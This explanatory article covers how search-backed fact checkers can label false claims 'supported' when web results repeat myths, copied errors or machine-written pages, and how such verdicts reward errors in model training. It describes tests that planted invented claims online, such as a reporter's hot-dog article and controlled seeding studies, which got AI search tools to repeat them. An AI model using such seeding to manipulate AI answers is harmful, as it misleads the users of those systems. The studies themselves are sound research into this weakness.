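# How false web evidence leads search-backed fact checkers to confirm errors and reward them in training

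## How a web search becomes a verdict and a reward

A search-backed verifier is a program that checks a claim by searching the web or a document store and having a language model judge the claim against what it finds. Researchers built such programs to score long answers from other language models, which can contain dozens of factual statements. A program can check a mathematics answer against a known solution and can run tests on code, whereas a biography has no answer key. People can check a biography by hand, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of about four dollars per answer. A fast verifier needs only seconds, so it can score each answer a model writes during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chen's team, at Meta, trained a model this way.

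But the verifier has only web pages to rely on, and web pages repeat mistakes. For example, many people believe, and many pages repeat, the myth that Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school. A primary source, meaning a document that establishes a fact at first hand, disproves it. Einstein's 1896 leaving certificate from the cantonal school in Aarau, Switzerland, shows the top mark of 6 in both algebra and geometry.

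### One answer, claim by claim

Suppose a user asks what Einstein was like as a pupil, and the model answers that he grew up in Munich, failed mathematics at school, and published the special theory of relativity in 1905. Two designs from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore, show how a verifier checks such an answer, and later designs mostly keep their outline. Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) proposed VeriScore, partly to fix problems with SAFE.

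SAFE and VeriScore both start by splitting the answer into claims. In SAFE, a language model extracts the claims, rewrites vague references (so that "he" becomes "Albert Einstein"), then decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues ran these steps on five texts and found that the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and that more than half of the removed claims were relevant. VeriScore extracts claims in one step. Its model takes one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, and lists the claims in that sentence that someone could check against an outside source. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. The Einstein answer yields three claims, each understandable on its own.

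The fact checker then searches for evidence. SAFE has a language model write the Google queries in several steps. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query, so it searches for "Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school" or something very close. It keeps the title, link and snippet (the line or two of text that Google displays under a result) from up to ten results, and does not open the pages. The full pages seem to add little for claims the snippets leave undecided. When Song and colleagues read the pages behind the results for 15 such claims, the extra text confirmed only one.

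The third step produces the verdict, the verifier's label for one claim. Under VeriScore's rule, a claim is supported only if some result supports each part of it and no result contradicts any part. A claim is inconclusive if it has both supporting and contradicting results, or if no result addresses one of its parts. Song and colleagues then merge "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single label, "unsupported", which leaves two possible verdicts. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider whether a link leads to a trustworthy source, but no rule for doing so.

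The verdict on the Einstein myth depends on which ten snippets the search returns. Many pages debunk the myth, and if the snippets include one of those and a page that repeats it, the claim falls in the inconclusive group and is labeled unsupported. If all ten snippets come from motivational blogs, quotation sites and forum posts that repeat the story, both conditions hold and the verdict is "supported".

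For ordinary claims, a web search usually turns up either support or no evidence, and rarely a contradiction. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims from model answers against their search results. They marked 176 as supported, 128 as lacking evidence, 9 as contradicted, and 7 as having evidence on both sides. So the condition about contradictions decided the label for only 16 of the 320 claims. These were ordinary claims, and a famous myth may well attract more rebuttals.

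Some systems define support more loosely. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting long answers, counts a claim as supported if at least one passage in the source, which may be Google Search, "undebatably supports" it. Taken literally, this rule would count the Einstein myth as supported if a single blog post repeated it, whatever the other nine results contained.

Last, the program counts. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, precision is $P = S/T$. Precision alone would favour an answer with one safe claim, so VeriScore adds a recall term, $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is the median number of claims in the answers that models give in the same domain. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

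$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

When $S$ is below $K$, this simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, so for an answer of fixed length, each additional "supported" verdict raises the score by the same amount. For biographies, Song and colleagues set $K$ at 26. An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them marked "supported", scores 40/51, or about 0.78. If one of those 20 is the Einstein myth, the answer still gets that score, whereas it would have scored 38/51, or about 0.75, had the verifier rejected the myth.

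### Verifiers in 2026

VeriScore is still widely used, usually with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models to write only what they are confident of, runs it with GPT-5. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used it in October to compare five factuality training methods under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues rewrote VeriScore to run its steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. *VeriFastScore* (2025) instead gains speed by using a single fine-tuned model to extract and judge the claims together.

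Other groups have replaced the fixed sequence of steps with a model that decides when to search. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a verifier that groups related claims, searches only for groups it is unsure about, and reuses what it finds. It needs about three searches per answer, compared with their counts of 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE. The verifier in *OpenFC* (2026) can visit pages as well as search, so it can read more than the search snippets.

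The question put to the judging model has barely changed since 2024. A prompt in *ElementCheck* (August 2026) defines a claim as supported "by the search results" if they support everything in it and contradict nothing. VeriScore's 2024 prompt has the same definition, nearly word for word.

### "Supported" is not "true"

The wording goes back to a decision by Min and colleagues in *FActScore* (2023), the metric from which SAFE took its extraction prompt. They wrote that earlier work had treated factual precision as a matter of one global truth, and argued that the truthfulness of a statement should instead depend on a particular knowledge source that end users consider trustworthy and reliable. FActScore therefore measures whether the source supports a claim and leaves open whether the claim is true. Its source was Wikipedia, and it checked each claim in a biography against one article chosen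 in advance. The decision makes sense in that setting, since two people who disagree about Einstein can still agree on what his Wikipedia article contains.

It also rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, sets out: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. SAFE and VeriScore kept the label "supported" but replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Web pages constantly conflict and overlap, so the last assumption no longer holds. A search engine ranked the ten results for a query, and no user chose them as trustworthy.

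It is easy to treat a supported claim as a correct one. Chen and colleagues, in explaining their results, write of "correct facts (supported claims)", as if the two were the same. Amatya and colleagues are more careful and call such scores proxies for factuality, because they assess whether claims are consistent with the retrieved evidence. They also measured how much the scores depend on that evidence. When they checked the claims in model-written biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that writes long answers, although the claims were just as true as before. Passages from the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

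A claim is true or false, and the verdict is "supported" or "not supported", so there are four combinations.

| | Verdict: supported | Verdict: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Correct acceptance: "Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905" | Missed truth: "Einstein's certificate of 1896 shows the top mark in algebra", when no result mentions the certificate |
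| **Claim is false** | **False support**: "Einstein failed mathematics at school", when the results repeat the myth | Correct rejection: "Einstein studied chemistry in Oslo", when no result confirms it |

False support is a "supported" verdict on a false claim. The opposite error, the missed truth in the top right corner, is common. Amatya and colleagues point out that a true claim gets the same label as a false one when the search finds no support for it.

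A verifier can find false support for a claim by misreading an accurate page. For example, a page might correctly report that Einstein failed the entrance examination for the Zurich polytechnic in 1895 despite excellent marks in mathematics and physics, and the verifier might take this as support for "Einstein failed mathematics". A stronger language model would probably read the page correctly.

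If a web page states outright that Einstein failed mathematics at school, it supports that false claim, so a verifier that reads the page perfectly will still return "supported". Improving the verifier's reading doesn't fix this, because the error is in the page.

Most work on better verifiers tries to stop them from misreading evidence. Zheng and colleagues looked for cases where their verifier had collected enough evidence for the right label but gave the wrong one. They built 794 training pairs from such cases, each with the wrong label and the corrected one, and 405 of the corrections changed "supported" to "unsupported". If a verifier finds ten pages that repeat a myth and labels the myth "supported", there is no such error to correct, because the label fits the evidence. Their paper also reports a "False Support Rate", the share of claims with the reference label "unsupported" that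 the verifier marks as supported. The reference label also records support rather than truth, so the rate would exclude a myth that the annotators' evidence supported.

### From verdicts to training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It is best seen as a probability distribution over answers, which training shifts. Given the question about Einstein's schooldays, the policy puts some probability on answers that contain the myth, some on answers that mention his good marks, and the rest on everything else it might write.

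Each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. A support-based reward rises with the number or share of claims that the verifier marks as supported. Chen and colleagues use a reward of this type, with further terms for detail and relevance. The truth of a claim affects such a reward only through the verifier's verdict.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common way to turn rewards into changes in probability. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the program scores each one and compares the score with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely, and answers below it become less likely. The program usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*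 (2025) explains. Chen and colleagues only subtract the average and sample four answers per question.

Suppose the four answers all contain the same two true claims about Munich and relativity, which the search confirms. Two of them add that Einstein failed mathematics, and the other two add that his certificate shows top marks. For simplicity, the reward is the share of claims that the search supports. If the search confirms the myth and finds nothing about the certificate, the rewards are 1, 1, 2/3 and 2/3. The average is 5/6, so the two answers with the myth score 1/6 above it and the two accurate ones 1/6 below, and the update makes the myth more likely. If the search had also confirmed the certificate, all four answers would have scored 1, and this group would not have pushed the policy either way.

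Training to maximize reward can move a model far from where it started, so the training loss often also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. GRPO adds it directly to the loss without changing the rewards, and a coefficient, usually written $\beta$, sets its weight. But the starting model may itself have learned the Einstein story from the web. If it already repeated the myth fairly often, the policy incurs only a very small penalty for repeating it somewhat more often.

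## Myths, copied errors and machine-written pages in search results

When a verifier reads its evidence correctly and still marks a false claim as supported, the mistake was already on a web page. Mistakes get there in roughly three ways. People repeat a myth because they believe it. Writers and websites copy one mistaken source, and then copy each other. Language models make up details, and site owners publish the text without checking it. A deliberate lie can spread in any of these ways.

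How a false claim got onto the web affects what else a search will return. A famous myth has usually attracted corrections, so the results may include both the myth and its corrections. An obscure copied error can go unnoticed for years, and few people have had time or reason to rebut an event that a language model recently invented.

### A myth that outlived its correction

The story that Einstein failed mathematics was in print by 1935, when Robert Ripley's newspaper feature *Believe It or Not!* carried it under the headline "Greatest living mathematician failed in mathematics". According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Einstein* (2007), a rabbi in Princeton showed Einstein the clipping, and Einstein answered that he had never failed in mathematics and had mastered differential and integral calculus before he was fifteen. Scores of books and thousands of websites were still repeating the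 story when Isaacson wrote, often to reassure pupils with poor marks.

The myth that Einstein failed mathematics at school could have spread without anyone lying. It could have started as a careless retelling of his failed entrance examination in 1895, though this is a guess. Bloggers who repeat it in posts about perseverance have no particular reason to check his Swiss school certificate.

The Einstein story is famous enough that a search for it will often return a rebuttal. A verifier is more likely to be misled by myths that fewer people have corrected.

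### One invented nickname and its copies

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a seventeen-year-old, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal is also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had made up the name after he and his brother saw coatis on a trip to Brazil and mistook them for aardvarks. Eric Randall told the story in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (*New Yorker*, 2014).

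About a year after the edit, Breves searched for the phrase and found hundreds of websites about coatis. The name later appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from the University of Chicago. In 2014, Randall found that the Wikipedia article still included the nickname and now cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article for it. A Google search found no use of the phrase before Breves's edit, so the newspaper had almost certainly taken it from Wikipedia, directly or through other sites. Wikipedia was therefore citing a text derived from itself, which is called circular citation.

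Errors in Wikipedia spread easily because its licence lets anyone reproduce its articles. Reference sites and aggregators copy the articles in bulk, and programs scrape those sites in turn. If Wikipedia's editors later correct an error, each copy keeps it until its owner updates the page.

Suppose a verifier had checked the claim "The coati is also known as the Brazilian aardvark" in 2012. Many snippets would have agreed with it, and there would have been little to contradict it, because hardly anyone knew that the name was a joke. Restricting the search to Wikipedia, as FActScore does, would not have helped. Someone checking by hand might also have accepted the name, since it came with a reference to a national newspaper. (A nickname is a slightly odd example, because a name that enough people use becomes a real one. A wrong date of birth or a misprinted dose stays wrong however many sites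 carry it.)

### An update that Google never made

In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (making pages rank well), describes a machine-made error. In 2025 she asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the latest news in her field. The answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", a broad change to the way Google ranks pages, which Google had supposedly just released with an emphasis on "deeper expertise". Ray knew the update was fictitious because Google had not given core updates names in years, it already used "Perspectives" for a feature of its results pages, and a real update would have filled her inbox.

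Perplexity had cited two pages for the story, both on the blogs of search-optimisation agencies, and Ray judged both to be AI-generated. She found that the story had spread to multiple websites. When she wrote her article in 2026, ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) still answered questions about the "Perspectives" update by explaining its supposed effects. When she probed further, the model she was questioning seemed to have the information that no such update had happened.

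In what Ray calls her working theory, a language model invents a detail while writing an article. Automated systems at other sites collect and rewrite articles, so the detail appears on several more pages, and further sites collect it from those. An AI search engine then cites the pages. Ray saw the answers and the pages they cited, but she inferred the earlier steps and that a language model wrote the pages.

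Events that never happened are especially hard to refute with a search. Google announces its real updates but has no reason to publish a page denying each imaginary one. A list of real updates omits the "Perspectives" update, but a judging model may well treat that list as irrelevant rather than as a contradiction. In that case, two agency blogs are enough for a "supported" verdict.

Machine-written pages about a real event can also appear before reliable reporting does. While Google's March 2026 core update was still rolling out, a Search Engine Journal writer found several AI-generated articles that claimed to list the winners and losers but named no sites.

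### When one page is enough

Several pages supported the "Perspectives" story, but in February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed that one page could be enough. He published a made-up article on his personal website that named him the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. According to his BBC report, quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim within 24 hours. ChatGPT repeated it too, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had started with a tip about how AI tools could be manipulated.

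This was much easier because the topic was obscure. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's trend data for it is a flat line, so almost nobody had been searching for it. Google told the BBC that such "data voids" can lead to lower-quality results, and said it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in these cases.

Ray had run a similar test the month before, with an article about another fictitious Google update. Within a day, AI Overviews presented the update as fact, although her site was the only source for it. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it did not match Google's official communications. Ray wondered whether her site's good standing had helped. Germain's site had very few visitors, so his result suggests good standing was not essential.

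Two anecdotes don't show how often this works. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran controlled tests on ten AI search platforms, some mainly Chinese and some mainly English. They published material about an invented concept that had not appeared on the web before, and eight of the ten platforms cited it within seven days. The citations took from 24 hours to more than five days to appear. In the most strongly affected set of answers, details planted in the posts appeared in 65.7% of later responses.

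In the same tests, articles on a self-hosted blog were still uncited after a week, even when there were 40 of them. So others can't count on repeating Germain's success with a personal site. Liu and colleagues also chose topics with little competing material, and they explicitly do not claim that a publisher can reliably change whatever answer it likes.

They also analyzed 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains to see where citations normally come from. On the platform where citations were most concentrated, 20 domains received 70.8% of them. The team then tested 22 publishing platforms connected with the frequently cited domains. On 15, new users faced only low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. A frequently cited site can therefore carry pages that no editor has read.

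A verifier starts from a claim rather than a question, but VeriScore's rule would also have accepted the hot-dog claim if Germain's page had been among the results and no other page had contradicted it. Few training questions concern that topic, but many long answers include details about minor officials, small companies or local events, and there may be only one relevant web page for some of those details.

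### How many cited pages are machine-written

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) estimates how often AI search engines rely on machine-written text. The researchers put 712 English-language questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Real users had originally typed the questions into AI search engines or a climate chatbot, and the researchers removed any that mainly concerned countries other than the United States.

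The four systems cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram classed 3,056 pages, or about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

These figures depend on the detector. Pangram made no mistakes in a test on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 newly generated ones. Allaham and Diakopoulos then tried it on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, and it classed 33 as human. If a language model wrote all 105, as the researchers assume, Pangram misses almost a third of such articles, and the 16% figure is too low. Pangram may also count pages as AI-generated when their writers used a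 language model only to fix the grammar.

Most of the flagged pages were on sites that the engines seldom cited. The 25 most cited domains received almost a quarter of all citations but contained only 2.9% of the flagged pages. Two thirds of the domains with any flagged pages had exactly one. Some flagged pages were on respectable sites, including PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers. Twenty-eight were on factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that it is not perfect, so a verifier that retrieves one of its pages is checking one language model's claims against another's output.

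The researchers did not check whether the pages were accurate, so the 16% figure estimates machine authorship, not error. It also describes AI search engines, whereas SAFE and VeriScore use ordinary Google results, and the two kinds of search return different pages. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and collected the ordinary results, any AI Overview, and the sources cited by Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three provided sources for 7,439 queries. On average, only 18% of the pages in either the ordinary results or the AI Overview appeared in both.

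Ordinary search was significantly more likely than AI Overviews to return popular, government and educational websites. One reason may be that AI Overviews are less likely to use sites that block Google's AI crawler, the program that collects pages for its AI products. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite evidence that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that publish misinformation. A verifier that uses ordinary search may therefore retrieve fewer machine-written pages than the audit found, while one built on an AI search product might retrieve about as many.

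### How often false claims reach the answer

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that multiple AI models had given it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. The subjects included AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes. The errors occurred both before and after the charity had published articles about the claims, so a published correction does not guarantee that a model will answer correctly.

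According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?*, confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of the charity's fact checks in a period that ended in March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Much of this content is faked video and audio. A verifier that reads only text would encounter these fakes through pages that describe the recordings as genuine.

A fixed set of questions shows how often chatbots go wrong better than examples of errors do. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot pointed out that false premise, but across all 30 questions the chatbots corrected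 the false story about three quarters of the time.

NPR put the same questions to traditional search engines, and those results are more informative about a verifier's evidence than the chatbots' scores are. It counted a search as a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. VeriScore would mark a false claim as supported in roughly the same situation, and this happened more often than a chatbot failed to challenge the story at all. The chatbots, which could also search the web, apparently did better than a reader who relied on the first page of links.

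The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, failing to challenge the false stories more often than the links did. Google's summaries usually corrected the false story, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not. So putting a language model between the search results and the reader can make things better or worse. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context. The first objection is fair for estimating an overall error rate, but it matters less here because a verifier makes this sort of query whenever it looks up a false claim from a model's answer.

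Chatbots did better in a more recent test, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, lists the five models as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

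Out-of-date information caused more trouble. TRT Haber reports that some answers from Gemini and Claude gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although the rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. In mid-September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Outdated pages can mislead a verifier in much the same way as copied errors. A page giving the £8.86 rate may have been correct when it was written, and other sites may have copied the number accurately. Together they now support a false claim, even though there may have been no original mistake for a fact checker to rebut.

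### A search pool that is two-thirds synthetic

These audits examine the web as it is. For *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) instead built a small search environment where they could control the share of machine-written pages. All three work for Naver, the South Korean search company.

They randomly selected 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with answers that people have checked. For each question they retrieved ten pages through Google, for a total of 10,000 original documents. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model that a content farm might choose, write 20 further articles per question. For each article, they gave the model a random combination of the original pages and told it to merge them into a coherent text optimised for search engines.

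In each of 20 rounds, Yu and colleagues added one synthetic article per question to the ten originals, so the synthetic share rose from zero to 67% (20 of 30). After each addition, a ranking program chose the top ten documents, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, then judged whether the answer agreed with the MS MARCO reference. The researchers compared GPT-5-nano itself as the ranker with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving more weight to rare words.

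| Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, language model | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Synthetic pages made up 67% of the pool but around 80% of the top ten results from both rankers, so both ranked them disproportionately high. The share was even higher among the documents cited in the answers, reaching 87% with BM25 by the last round. Accuracy hardly changed, so someone monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed that machine-written text had replaced most of the evidence.

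Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" and describe the resulting system as brittle. Their experiment supports "deceptively healthy" better than it supports "brittle". Every synthetic article was a rewrite of some of the same ten Google pages, so a top ten full of these articles contains little independent evidence. An error in the original pages could spread through the rewrites and look like agreement between many sources. But the researchers did not plant an error in those pages and follow it through the rounds, so the brittleness is a reasonable inference, not a tested result.

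A separate run tested added pages that were deliberately wrong. GPT-5-nano wrote articles without seeing the original pages, and a second step replaced facts in them with plausible but incorrect ones. These articles got much less exposure. At the end, when they made up 67% of the pool, BM25 gave them 19% of the top ten places, down from a peak of 24% at the halfway point, and the language-model ranker gave them less than 0.1%. Even under BM25, the answering model almost never cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%.

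Yu and colleagues conclude that the language-model ranker detects and suppresses low-quality documents, but it may have rejected the misleading articles because they matched the questions less well, rather than because they were false. The search-optimised articles drew on the Google pages and included distinctive keywords from them, while the misleading articles did neither. A false article that matched the question closely might have ranked much higher.

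The researchers also had GPT-5-mini compare every document in the three collections with the reference answers. It judged 66.8% of the search-optimised synthetic articles to be correct, compared with 51.7% of the original Google pages they had crowded out and 38.4% of the deliberately misleading articles.

The synthetic articles were more likely to contain the expected answer, but this doesn't mean that almost half of Google's results were false. The judge had a single reference answer for each question and presumably counted a page that never gave the answer as incorrect. Some of the references are probably also out of date, since Microsoft first released MS MARCO in 2016. Merging pages probably accounts for much of the synthetic articles' advantage. If each page has a 50% chance of containing the answer, at least one of two unrelated pages will contain it 75% of the time. Pages about the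 same question are related, and a model can lose or garble a fact when it combines them, so a smaller gain of about 15 percentage points is plausible.

The same small model wrote both synthetic collections. The articles it based on Google results were correct more often than their sources. The articles it wrote without those results, using a second step that altered the facts, were correct much less often. A filter that removed every machine-written page would have removed both the misleading articles and the most accurate collection in the experiment, while keeping false claims written by people, such as the Brazilian aardvark.

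## How the search step selects pages that agree with the claim

Whether a verifier sees a false page, a correction, or both depends heavily on the search query. VeriScore searches for the claim itself, and systems that write separate queries tend to stay close to it. In *JointCQ* (2025), which generates claims and queries together, the prompt specifies a query "specifically targeting the claim to be verified". The query writer in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) produces several queries per claim and varies them with synonyms and questions, but still starts from the claim's keywords and names.

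### A query in the claim's own words

If the query is "Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school", a blog post containing that sentence matches every word. A page about his leaving certificate may contain "Einstein", "Aarau" and "algebra" but neither "failed" nor "mathematics", so a word-matching formula such as BM25 will score it much lower. Search engines that compare meanings also favor pages that assert the claim, though less strongly, because those pages are very close to it in meaning. Google also uses other signals, so a good page with few matching words can still come first.

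False pages probably have the biggest advantage in search results when the false story uses a distinctive phrase, because reliable outlets are unlikely to use it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, recorded the Google results of people who were checking news articles. One false article had a headline beginning "U.S. faces engineered famine". Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable news site, while none of the queries that included "famine" without "engineered" in front of it did.

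Across all the false articles in that experiment, 77% of queries that used the article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the false article itself lowers these figures to 57% and 18%. People chose their own queries, so other differences between the searches may also have contributed to the gap.

Only about 9% of the queries were an exact headline or web address, whereas VeriScore always searches for the full claim. But claims extracted from a model's answer are plain sentences that seldom contain a slogan. "Brazilian aardvark" is an exception because the unusual phrase was itself the error.

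### Searching can make people believe false news

Aslett and colleagues tested whether searching helps people recognise false news. In five experiments, people in the United States judged popular articles, and professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same articles served as the standard. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

| Experiment | Comparison | Time since publication | Judgements of false articles | Increase in "true" ratings |
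|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People encouraged to search and people who were not | Within 48 hours | 2,275 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | Within 48 hours | 2,020 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | The same people before and after searching | 3 to 6 months | 1,964 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | The same people before and after searching, COVID-19 articles only | Within 72 hours | 772 | 6.7 points |
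| 5 | People required to search with Google and people who were not | Within 72 hours | 1,485 | 10.7 points |

The relative increases in the first four experiments were between 18% and 22%. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article as false switched to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article switched to "false".

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the search results. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their links from unreliable news sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. This is consistent with bad results causing the rise but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign the results at random.

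Searching also increased belief in true news, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the fifth, so search can help people as well as mislead them. People seem to have treated matching coverage as confirmation, and both true and false stories often had such coverage.

Other studies found that searching helped. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos at 2.2 on average before an internet search and 1.9 after it. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* also found that online search reduced false beliefs on average. Perhaps those topics had attracted more rebuttals. But the passage of time doesn't guarantee a rebuttal, since in Aslett's third experiment searching had nearly the same harmful effect months after the articles were published.

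A verifier may judge the results better than these participants did. It still has to judge whatever the search returns.

### Ten results, or four passages

A correction can exist and match the query, yet rank too low to reach the verifier. If a tenth of the relevant pages correct a myth and the search draws pages from them at random, ten results will contain no correction about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). With three results, the figure is 73%. Real rankings aren't random, so a correction is less likely to appear in the results if pages that repeat the myth match the query better, and more likely if the search engine favours reliable sites.

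Some verifiers also cut pages into passages. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares its own training method with one that uses VeriScore as the reward. Its version of VeriScore gave the judge four passages per claim, each of up to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. If an article tells the Einstein story in its first paragraph and corrects it several paragraphs later, the story and the correction could end up in separate passages. The passage with the story would probably rank higher because it shares more words with the claim.

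A verifier that decides when to stop searching can miss the correction even without a tight limit. The verifier in *ToE* (Tree of Evidence; Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each claim from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be true and on how reliable that judgement is. It can stop once reliability exceeds 0.7 and the truth score is above 0.7 or below 0.3. Several pages that confidently repeat a myth could satisfy both conditions, particularly since the language model that sets the training targets for reliability takes into account how much evidence there is and how well the sources agree.

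The agent that runs ToE's searches learns from a reward that rises with reliability and subtracts 0.01 for each search. This could discourage it from looking for a rebuttal, because conflicting evidence may lower reliability. The reward partly offsets this by adding half the size of any change in the truth score. If a rebuttal lowers reliability by 0.2 and moves the truth score by 0.3, these two terms add up to −0.05, before bonuses for new or authoritative evidence.

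The verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained can stop even earlier, since it searches only when it is unsure about a group of claims. If its underlying language model has learned the Einstein myth and is confident about it, the verifier may not search at all.

### False claims that no page denies

Retrieving more results won't help if nobody has written a correction. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argued in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that this is normal for new misinformation. Their main example is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Credible outlets would probably report this if it were true. Because it was false, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks until a fact-checker took up the claim.

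Glockner and colleagues examined how PolitiFact and Snopes, both American fact-checking organisations, had refuted 100 misleading claims. They set aside 25 that depended on things like manipulated images or scam websites. The fact-checkers had refuted only 20 of the other 75 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim, such as a transcript showing that a politician had in fact answered a question about the coronavirus.

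In 49 cases the fact-checkers needed to know where the claim came from. They showed that the reasoning behind 35 of these claims was wrong and that the other 14 came from sources such as a satirical article. The shark claim assumed that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. A verifier who didn't know this could read an accurate list of vaccine ingredients and find nothing about sharks that contradicted the claim. The fact-checkers rejected five more claims because no trusted evidence supported them, and relied entirely on experts to refute one.

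The researchers also looked at what a search engine returns for false claims, using MultiFC, a large collection of claims from fact-checking sites with Google results for each. They first looked for results that revealed a fact-checker's verdict. An automatic filter found such results for 69.7% of 16,244 false claims. The researchers then read the results for 100 claims where the filter had found none, and 32 of these had such results too.

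The search found no fact-check for the other 68 claims. For 37 of them, no snippet supported or refuted any part of the claim. Only five had a snippet that refuted any part. For the remaining 26, at least one snippet supported the claim at least in part, and none refuted any of it. VeriScore would not necessarily accept all 26, since it requires support for every part of a claim, but its condition about contradictions would not have ruled out any of them.

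These claims had spread widely enough for a fact-checker to notice. A mistake about a minor official in a model-written biography has probably never had a fact-check, so it resembles the 68 claims in that respect. But it has probably spread less, and a support-based reward still requires a page that supports it. Under a contradiction-based reward, a false claim gets through whenever no page contradicts it.

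AVeriTeC, a 2023 collection of 4,568 real-world claims, was designed to exclude evidence published after each claim was made, so that a verifier could not simply look up the answer. ToE, by contrast, includes fact-checking sites among the places it searches. Both approaches make sense, because a test of whether a verifier can refute new claims should exclude existing fact-checks, while a deployed verifier should use them.

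### When the debunking page appears

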